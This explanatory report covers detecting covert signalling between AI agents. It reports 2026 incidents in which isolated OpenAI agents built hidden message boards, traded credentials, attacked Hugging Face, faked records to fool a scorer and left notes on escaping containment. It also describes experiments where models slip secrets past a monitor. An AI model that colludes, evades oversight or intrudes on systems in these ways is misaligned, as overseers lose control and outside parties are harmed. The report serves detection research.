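# Detecting covert signalling between AI agents through timing, shared resources, output patterns and changes to the environment

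## What counts as a covert signal

AI agents signal covertly when one passes information to another through a channel that their overseers do not watch or cannot read. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps towards a task, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies often run several agents at once and rely on them to work independently, as when one checks another's work, or to communicate only in messages that a monitor can read. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches agents for behaviour their operator did not approve. Agents that signal covertly could fix prices, let each other's mistakes pass or share confidential data while every message in the log looked ordinary.

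Suppose two agents share a machine but are not allowed to exchange messages. One reads customer files and pauses slightly longer before its next step whenever a file shows a missed loan payment. The other can measure the delay. A log of a few hundred steps might establish beyond reasonable doubt that the longer pauses are linked to missed payments, but not whether they are messages. Files on late payers may be longer and take more time to read. The other agent may never look at the delay, or it may have learned to infer a missed payment from a delay that would have occurred anyway. Most of the difficulty in detecting covert signals is in telling these cases apart.

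### Routes that information can take

The pause is an example of signalling by timing. Agents can also signal through their use of shared resources, their choice among equivalent outputs, or their changes to a shared environment.

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls first encountering a shared-resource channel at a meeting of a team building a secure operating system. The designer explained that a process with access to secrets could signal to one without such access by using up the disk quota, since the unprivileged process could tell when the quota had run out. Millen had just proved mathematically that the system satisfied the standard security model of the day, but that model governed access to data and did not cover this kind of channel.

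People could signal covertly by choosing between equivalent messages long before computers. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On the limits of steganography*, retell the story of a censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The two words mean the same thing, so the question makes little sense unless the choice between them carried additional information.

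The ant trail is the usual example of signalling through changes to a shared environment. An ant returning from food deposits pheromone, and later ants follow the trail and strengthen it without addressing one another. Biologists call this stigmergy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinate the same way, openly and usefully, through shared documents, code repositories and task queues. The unsanctioned message board that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used in July 2026 is also an example of signalling through a shared environment.

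Engineers can narrow these routes but have little hope of closing them all. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for running AI agents that forbids them to send each other raw data. It lists the ways an agent could still signal: the interval between calls to an interface, the length of an output, whether the agent makes a call at all, and which of several legitimate summaries or orderings it picks. To limit these channels, the system would send requests in fixed time windows and pad outputs to fixed sizes. The stated aim is to leave only channels slow enough to model and monitor.

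### Covert channels and side channels

The idea of a covert channel comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service program. The confinement problem is to let the program do its work while ensuring it cannot leak the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels include files that the owner can later read. Legitimate channels include the bill, whose exact amount could encode a few bits. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example was the program's effect on system load, which another program can observe as a change in performance.

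Two of Lampson's remarks still matter for detecting such channels. He noted that noise does not close a channel, because suitable coding can get information through reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where an operator cannot block a channel, Lampson's easier alternative was to limit its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information.

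Later writers widened the term to include storage channels, and they divide covert channels into storage and timing channels. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the definitions that the US Department of Defense used. In a storage channel, one process writes to a location, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. In a timing channel, a process varies its own use of a resource, such as processor time, so that another process observes a change in response time. By these definitions, the disk quota is a storage channel and the pause is a timing channel. Gligor adds that the two are not fundamentally different in theory, since a designer can turn one into the other by adding or removing a clock. The division is still used. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for the two types, and under the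 US federal security control reproduced on CSF Tools' *SC-31* page, organisations choose whether to look for storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimate the maximum bandwidth of what they find. The division matters for monitoring AI agents because it affects which records to keep. A log of file contents preserves evidence of storage channels, but it needs accurate timestamps to preserve evidence of timing channels.

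A side channel can use the same hardware as a covert channel, but the sender's role is different. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system design, uses "covert channel" in the narrow sense, where sender and receiver collude. In a side channel, the sender is a victim who leaks information through normal operation. Because both ends of a covert channel cooperate, it represents the worst case for how much information can get through. *Seeds of SEED* (2021) illustrates the difference with a processor's power draw. An attacker who has tapped the power supply can infer when someone else's program is running an intensive task, which is a side channel. An attacker who also controls the program can make the processor work or sleep on purpose, which turns the power supply into a covert channel. A detector that measures only how much the power draw reveals about the program could return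 the same reading in both cases.

### Hiding a message in permitted traffic

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons posed a companion problem in which the parties, unlike Lampson's, are allowed to communicate. Two accomplices are held in separate cells, and the warden lets them exchange messages through trustees who report to him. He allows this because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. He also suspects an escape plan, so he reads everything and passes on only what looks innocent. The prisoners accept these terms because they have no other way to coordinate. They try to set up what Simmons called a subliminal channel, a secret exchange hidden in messages that the warden reads and finds innocent.

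Millen distinguishes covert channels, which connect processes that have no permission to communicate, from information hiding, in which parties who may talk about certain subjects "piggyback" contraband on the permitted content. The distinction matters to an operator of AI agents because it determines what a monitor has to look for. If the agents should work in isolation, the operator faces Lampson's problem, and any reliable flow of information between them is a breach. If they may talk in readable English, the operator faces Simmons's problem, and the monitor has to find an extra message inside the permitted communication.

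Steganography is the craft of hiding a message in innocent-looking content so that nobody notices it is there. Its theory compares the pattern of output an agent would produce if it were hiding nothing, called the cover distribution, with the pattern it produces when it hides a message. The more similar the two patterns are, the harder it is to tell which one produced a given output. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, defines detection for AI agents as a statistical test of which pattern generated the messages, tool calls and timings in a log.

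### Signals and cues

Biologists have had to define what makes a behaviour a signal in animals, whose intentions they cannot ask about. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) sets out a widely used definition by the evolutionary theorist Thom Scott-Phillips. A signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A cue prompts an evolved response but did not itself evolve to do so. For example, a predator's height may frighten other animals, but predators did not evolve to be tall in order to inform them. Coercion evolved because of its effect on others but works without an evolved response, as when a push makes an animal move.

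Cues can turn into signals. A dog about to bite bares its teeth, and in the account Smit reports, this was at first only a cue. Animals that noticed it could avoid injury by fleeing or threatening back. Once others responded to bared teeth, selection acted on the display itself, and it became a threat that dogs now use in contests. The display may have changed little in appearance as its function shifted from preparing to bite to threatening.

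The definition carries over to AI agents if something takes the place of natural selection. Training is the obvious candidate, since it strengthens behaviour that earned reward. An agent's own planning could also fill that role, if the agent pauses in order to inform another. The longer pause over late payers' files could begin as a cue, caused only by the length of the files. If training then rewarded the two agents for their joint results, and the second agent did better by responding to the pause, the first might come to pause because the second responds. The pause would then be a signal, though logs from the beginning and end of that process could look much alike.

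### Four questions for the evidence

A claim that one agent is covertly signalling to another therefore bundles several claims, each of which needs evidence of its own:

1. Does the behaviour depend on what the sender privately knows?
2. Does the receiver act on it?
3. Does it occur because of that effect?
4. Is it hidden from the monitor?

Here is how the answers come out for different versions of the pause.

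| What happens | Depends on private knowledge | Receiver acts on it | Occurs because of the effect | Hidden from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payers' files take longer to read, and the other agent ignores the delay | Yes | No | No | Does not arise |
| The other agent has learned to guess the fact from the same delay (a cue, or a side channel) | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The first agent pauses to inform the other, by a rule the operator wrote (an open signal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
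| The first agent pauses to inform the other, and the monitor cannot tell (a covert signal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Research on agents that learn to communicate has names for the properties behind the first two questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that a message changes what the other agent does, compared with no message. For covert signalling, the messages must depend on what the agent privately observes or does. Two agents on a busy machine, for example, may both slow down because of the load, and their delays will then be correlated although neither has told the other anything.

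Positive signalling can occur even when the other agent ignores the signal. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, on small games in which each player could send a message before acting. In one set-up, the messages carried information about the sender's next move, so an observer would have said the agents were communicating, but the messages had no effect on the other player. The informative pattern was a by-product of the task and the design of the agents' networks. The same team surveyed the measures then in use and found that most captured only positive signalling.

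Evidence about listening has to come from the receiver. In playback experiments, for example, biologists broadcast a recorded call and watch how animals respond. It is harder still to establish why the behaviour occurs, because that depends on its history or the agent's reasons for it. It would help to know whether the pause disappears when the other agent can no longer measure it, or whether it appeared in training only after the other agent had begun to respond.

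Whether a signal is hidden depends on the monitor. One that reads only text will miss every pause, but one with precise timestamps may detect them. Some papers use "covert" more loosely. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of coordination among AI agents, applies "covert communication" to any exchange that uses indirect, non-linguistic or structured signals instead of human language, even though a monitor might see such signals. Answering yes to all four questions does not establish collusion, which means cooperation towards an end the operators did not approve. Agents could use a hidden signal merely to divide up their work.

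### Measuring dependence and judging a detector

The usual measure of dependence is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For a private fact *x* and a behaviour *y* it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of the two. If fact and behaviour are independent, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

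Suppose the private fact is a fair coin flip, and the agent's pause, long or short, matches it 90% of the time. The two matching combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatches 0.05 each. If the pause were independent of the flip, each of the four would have probability 0.25. The matches contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.76, and the mismatches 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.23. The sum is about 0.53 bits per pause. A perfect match would give 1 bit, and a match half the time would give 0. A pause that matched only 10% of the time would also give about 0.53 bits, because a reader could reverse it.

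A low measured rate is no reason to dismiss a channel. Millen noted that US government guidance once treated 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage, and asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at one bit per second. It would leak in under nine minutes. At 0.53 bits per pause, the same key would need at least about 960 pauses, which a busy agent might produce in a day. Many damaging facts are far shorter than a key. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that agents able to reason about what matters can use whatever capacity remains to leak the single most harmful yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis. Limiting the bits that leak would then not usefully limit the harm. The argument is theoretical, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits still protect data whose harm is spread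 over many bits.

An estimate of mutual information from a short log will usually be above zero even when no link exists. Mutual information can also be zero when a link does exist, as Lowe and colleagues show with a game whose payoffs change at random each round. One player truthfully announces its move, and the other always picks the best reply. Because the best reply depends on the payoffs, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often over many rounds. The mutual information between announcements and replies is therefore zero, although the second player uses every message. An analyst has to compare messages and replies across similar situations, which in this game means rounds with the same payoffs.

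A detector turns such measurements into a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Ghanem proposes to fix this rate in advance, at 1% or 0.1%, by setting the threshold on control runs without collusion. Over 100,000 innocent runs, those rates mean about 1,000 or 100 false alarms. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random guilty case scores above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many guilty cases when the false-alarm rate is low. If guilty and innocent scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of the guilty cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and only about 22% at 0.1%.

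## Incidents in which isolated AI agents communicated

In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up message boards in at least two places, a software service inside the company and a public wiki. In October, the company described a test in which it told agents to try to get information across the barriers between them, and they succeeded.

### The message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In spring 2026 many of these agents had no internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that many agents used with the same login. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a database file it could not reach, reasoned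 that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found similar notes, and the exchange grew.

By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet. By late June, they were trading commands, results and credentials. Their activity became so heavy that the store broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had started a new board there.

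Most of the July activity came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An operator who can watch only some runs closely might therefore start with runs on tasks that no model has solved.

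OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents on the main board had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents often asked for help in early posts, but later they mostly shared information and ideas, especially ways to cheat the program that scored the test.

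On 10 July an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents later joined an attack on the company's systems. They seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting those answers.

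### Warnings before and after the intrusion

OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed parts of this activity several times before anyone connected it to Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
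| 5 July | After the store broke down, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the store offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving the store's access rights | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. This was 69 days after the first message and 12 days after agents had set up the second board.

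The messages on both boards were readable text, so nobody had to break a code to discover either board. On 27 June, 46 days after the first message, responders correctly described what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues found many posts hard to interpret without a lot of context, although other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A reader could still see that agents were exchanging messages without understanding every abbreviation.

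The first failure was that OpenAI had not run its existing chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before acting. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after improving the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved.

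The second failure was in how people used the information they had. The leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about the board or grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen an agent use it in May. The staff on call in June knew about it but let the run continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded to some of the early signs.

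### Tracing messages from sender to receiver

The July records are unusually strong evidence of signalling because the investigators could often match a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

The senders passed on information that others did not have, such as credentials and experimental results. They also wrote to influence their readers. The agent that started the main board noted in its reasoning that "other agents may solve same or related tasks", then posted a request for help.

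Agents acted on the messages they read. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. This figure is less persuasive without a comparison group, as the data covered only agents that had used the board. The agents' written reasoning partly makes up for this, because they often gave a message as the reason for their next step.

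It is less clear that the agents were hiding the board from people. One agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents", and at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of tool use, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. But an agent that can fake a record for a scorer could fake one for a monitor, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

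To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the surviving transcripts captured a little over 90%. They also found some messages in other parts of the package store and on outside services. OpenAI set the date range, which excluded the boards that agents had used in training since May, and could redact non-public information.

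The investigators relied heavily on AI for their analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, powering about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied about what it read, but doubted they would have caught it if it had. The main counts and the order of events are probably sound, since the board preserves the messages and OpenAI reconstructed the intrusion separately, but more detailed claims about motives should be treated with more caution.

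OpenAI also reviewed the training runs to find out how the communication began. In some, an agent had left a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone, and started using the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Notes that had at first informed other agents by accident were now left for that purpose. OpenAI believes that the agents were generalising from training in which it had given them an approved tool for working together. In one training run that fed into the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

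### Posts on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported another message board, this one on the open internet. Their collusion.wiki report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade.

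Researchers could see what the agents wrote, when they wrote it, and which internet addresses visited the site. The first successful post dates from 24 May, and the earliest posts were lists of useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and agents began to address one another directly and share answers to their tasks. On 19 June one agent noticed that an administrator of the wiki was deleting pages, and it made a backup page that it expected to last longer. On 20 June an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

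Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June and returned on only two days in early July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site.

The rest of the account is the authors' best guess. They think the agents were working on timed questions that required them to look things up online, with permission to read web pages but not to write to them. They could not tell whether this was training or testing. It is reasonable to conclude from thousands of posts and the later visits that the agents belonged to OpenAI, although the company's own records would settle the question. The authors also believe this was a different group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

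The report's most serious inference is that OpenAI discovered the board and probably shut the activity down. The posts stopped a day after the first visits, which fits that inference, but the administrator's deletions might have driven the agents away, or the run might have ended. The visitor records show that someone looked at the wiki, but they don't show what that person concluded or told anyone else. The page's one-line summary, "OpenAI noticed and said nothing", is firmer than the wording in the body of the report. OpenAI's and METR's reports of 26 August do not explicitly mention the wiki.

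As far as the records show, a wiki administrator was the first person to notice, no more than 26 days after the first successful post. The public learned of it after more than three months. The messages were again readable, and anyone who opened the wiki's list of recent changes would have seen them. To catch them sooner, OpenAI would have had to check what its agents were doing on a site it did not run. The evidence about the agents is weaker than in the July case because the authors had no access to their chains of thought. The second agent's report that the restriction had failed is good evidence that it read the first agent's post, but no transcript confirms that it did what it claimed.

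### The October tests and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, reports that agents told to test the company's containment passed test secrets to one another through hardware that their separate virtual machines shared. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* says they did this "when asked", so the result does not show that they would do it unprompted. According to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and information about vulnerabilities, and the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. An ordinary agent would lack this help. Even so, the agents communicated without a permitted connection and left no readable messages for a monitor to find.

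OpenAI had been tightening isolation since July. It first removed the package store from the research environment and required each workload to run in its own small virtual machine. By mid-August it had removed other potentially vulnerable shared services, cut back standing access rights and added network controls, so that compromising one system would not give access to the internet.

In another lapse in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Huxiu reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then suspended training, testing and other use of its strongest models with tools for 11 days. OpenAI announced in October that work had resumed, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet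 access* reports that it had barred internet access for training its most advanced models. Agents now practise web tasks offline. This should prevent another board on a public wiki, but agents could still signal through a machine they share.

The changes to monitoring address the July failures more directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, run on every token the model produces. The probes pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the wider sequence of events. The company requires this monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly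 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Huxiu reports that in the September lapse, staff took about two and a half hours to stop the model after confirming the alert. That was far quicker than the response to the message boards, but well outside the standard OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The delay suggests that the process for pausing activity was not yet working reliably.

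The behaviours that OpenAI lists for its monitors include data theft, deception and attempts to defeat safeguards, but the lists do not name communication between agents as a separate target. The company's planned escalation rules treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a possible reason to escalate. If staff had followed such a rule on 27 June, the board alone would have been grounds for stopping the run. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers still doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable.

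### Cases that nobody noticed

A network scan, a broken service and odd requests about access rights, all side effects of the agents' activity, triggered the security alerts inside OpenAI. The wiki, which hardly anyone used, accumulated thousands of posts. Two agents that passed a single fact through the length of a pause would have left none of these signs. The known cases are therefore likely to be the conspicuous ones, and we cannot infer from them how often agents signal discreetly.

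OpenAI's search of its past training runs was not limited to cases flagged by alerts, and the company describes the cases it found there as rare. But the search relied largely on the agents' written reasoning, so it could easily have missed exchanges that they did not reason about openly. Several of the company's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues add that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

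Some cases are known only in outline. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the matter said that an agent had left instructions in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. The post calls for more details. The most important detail would be whether any later agent read the notes and acted on them.

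## Experiments on whether AI agents develop hidden signals

The agents on OpenAI's message boards wrote text that a person could read. Researchers have run laboratory experiments to find out whether agents also develop signals that a reader would miss. The experimenter knows the sender's secret, controls the reward and can rerun the receiver's decision with a different message. Investigators working from the logs of a real incident rarely have any of these advantages.

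### Agents that learned to signal in training

Agents can invent a way of signalling if training rewards them for working together. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks on puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the situation and all agents shared one reward. The agents could send short messages through a narrow channel, but the messages initially had no meaning. Shared meanings are hard to learn by trial and error because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, and without a reward the sender learns to stop sending it.

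One of the team's methods made this easier by joining the agents' networks during training. When the receiver did badly, the training algorithm traced the error back through the message and adjusted the sender to produce a more helpful one. After training, the agents could communicate only through the narrow channel. The messages almost certainly exist because of their effect on the receiver, since the algorithm used that effect to shape them.

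Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional space and gave them private goals, such as getting another agent to a landmark. The agents developed a simple language in which symbols stood for landmarks, actions and other agents. When they could not use symbols, they pointed with their gaze or guided one another by moving. When they could not do that either, some pushed other agents, which biologists would class as coercion rather than signalling. An overseer who had blocked the symbols and logged only messages would have missed the pointing.

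Neither experiment tested whether agents would hide their signals from a monitor. The agents also needed extensive training to develop a code from nothing, whereas a language model already has a language and much in common with other copies of itself. More recent experiments examine what such models do without further training.

### Games played in numbers

*When Numbers Start Talking* examines whether language models influence each other when they can exchange only numbers. The models played four standard two-player games in which each player either cooperates or does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, and in Harmony, by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, cooperating gives the best result, but only if both players do it. In Snowdrift, each player does best when only the other cooperates, but both do worst if neither does. The researchers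 gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality.

The January 2026 version reports results for GPT-4o alone. The October version adds Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 26,880 games, some lasting one round and others ten. In the main condition, the agents sent each other ten numbers before choosing. Their instructions presented the numbers as a message but did not assign the numbers a meaning. For comparison, other agents wrote in English, sent nothing, produced "random" numbers that were not meant to communicate anything, or saw numbers that a program had generated.

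The numbers that agents sent as messages were far from random. All four models relied heavily on a few numbers, often taken from the game's payoffs. The researchers measured entropy on a scale from 0, if an agent always used the same number, to 1, if it used all numbers equally often. In one-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o scored 0.39 when trying to communicate and 0.96 when trying to be random, while the computer program scored 0.98.

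The October version recommends that monitors look for this gap between agents' numbers and true randomness. That check alone would cause false alarms, because every model also fell short of true randomness when it tried to produce random numbers. For Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, these attempts partly overlapped with the numbers sent as messages.

The numbers' effect on play depended on the game and the model. They made little difference to GPT-4o in one-round games of Harmony or Snowdrift. But when a cooperative GPT-4o agent played a selfish one, exchanging numbers lowered cooperation from 49% to 34% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 52% to 35% in Stag Hunt. Selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging numbers, but only 2% of the time after exchanging English messages. Cooperative pairs of Mistral Large agents cooperated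 59% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing the program's random numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Because meaningless numbers can also change play, a change in play is weak evidence that one agent has told another anything.

A better test is whether an agent's choice depends on which numbers it received. The October version of *When Numbers Start Talking* measures the mutual information between an agent's choice and the most frequent number in the message it saw, for each combination of model, game and pair of personalities. The researchers then swapped messages between runs to see how much dependence would arise by chance. In one-round games, they found significant dependence in 21 of 60 testable combinations when agents sent the numbers as messages, and in none of 53 when the program generated them. But they also found it in 23 of 57 combinations (about three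 would be expected by chance) when agents had produced the numbers with no communicative purpose.

An agent's numbers may therefore work as cues, affecting the other player's choice whether or not the agent is trying to communicate. Another explanation is possible because one agent wrote first and the other replied after reading its numbers. If the first agent's numbers influenced both the reply and its own later choice, the reply and the choice would be correlated even if the first agent ignored the reply. Rerunning the first agent's choice with a different reply would help show whether the reply affected it.

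The numbers also poorly predicted what their sender would do. In Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the same exchange of numbers occurred in 18 of 50 runs, and the cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those 18. Because the researchers had told the agents to send messages, the experiment does not show whether agents would start signalling unprompted.

### Secrets in messages that a monitor approved

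*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents told to keep a secret. In the simpler of two games, the sender saw one of four secret values and picked one of four summaries of the same public report. The summaries were worded differently but gave the same information. The receiver guessed the value, and both agents learned only whether the guess was right. The sender was told to keep the value confidential and to maximise a team score, but not that the score came from correct guesses.

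After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents guessed correctly 95% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and six of the nine model pairings beat chance. Success could depend on which model had which role. Sol learned to read the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess in every final check.

In the harder game, the sender wrote its own messages. It played a security provider that knew which of four network connections was malicious. It had to keep this confidential while summarising a public report for a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. The team scored if the customer's agent blocked the right one. A monitor read each summary alongside the report, with instructions to stop any apparent disclosure, including coded messages.

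Five models each played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds, with Sol as both receiver and monitor. The researchers then checked the receiver's accuracy 16 times per game without letting either agent learn further. They counted a blocked message as a wrong answer.

| Sender | Summaries delivered | Accuracy with the sender's summaries | Accuracy with a standard reply | Accuracy without the receiver's history |
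|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% |

Sol's 98.8% accuracy means that each of its summaries carried about 1.9 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally likely secrets. The monitor usually allowed Luna's summaries, but they contained nothing the receiver could use. It blocked most of Sonnet's. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games.

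The receiver might have scored well by learning the secret from something other than the summaries. To test this, Dineen and colleagues replaced each summary with a reply that was the same for every secret. Accuracy in the Sol games fell to near chance, so the receiver had been relying on the summaries.

Next, they gave the receiver the original summaries but removed its memory of earlier rounds. Accuracy again fell to near chance. The receiver had learned from experience what the sender's wording meant, but the monitor had no such experience because it saw each summary in isolation. Without this memory, the receiver stands in for an outsider, a comparable agent that shares no private convention with the sender.

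Swapping messages gave the most direct evidence. The researchers gave Sol's receiver a summary that the sender had written for a different secret, and in all 160 tested decisions the receiver chose the connection that matched the substituted summary. Because they changed only the message, they could conclude that its wording caused the choice. The test on the number games showed only a correlation.

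Removing the receiver's history does not expose every hidden message. In one of the successful Opus games, the receiver still identified 13 of 16 secrets without memory of earlier rounds, so it must have worked out the code from the messages themselves. Some of Sol's and Terra's summaries contained an obvious code or claims that were not in the public report, which a stricter monitor might have caught. Of 320 final summaries from these two senders, 228 had neither fault. The receiver identified the secret from 220 of these 228 with its history and from 63 without it.

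In a separate set of the simpler games between Sol agents, accuracy was 95% when both agents remembered earlier rounds, 39% when only the receiver did and 25% when only the sender did. This is evidence that the sender used its record of past successes to decide what to send, which makes its choices look like signals rather than cues. The result does not show that agents leak secrets without an incentive, because the score rewarded the disclosure that the instructions forbade.

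The simpler games also suggest that an operator might detect a signal before the receiver can use it. After play ended, the researchers worked out which value each sentence had come to stand for and applied that key to messages from round four. The key decoded them 9.7 percentage points more accurately than the receiver had at the time. The key came from later messages, so an operator could not have had it at round four. But an operator who records both the secrets and the messages can test for a link between them without waiting for the receiver to succeed.

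### Traits passed on through training data

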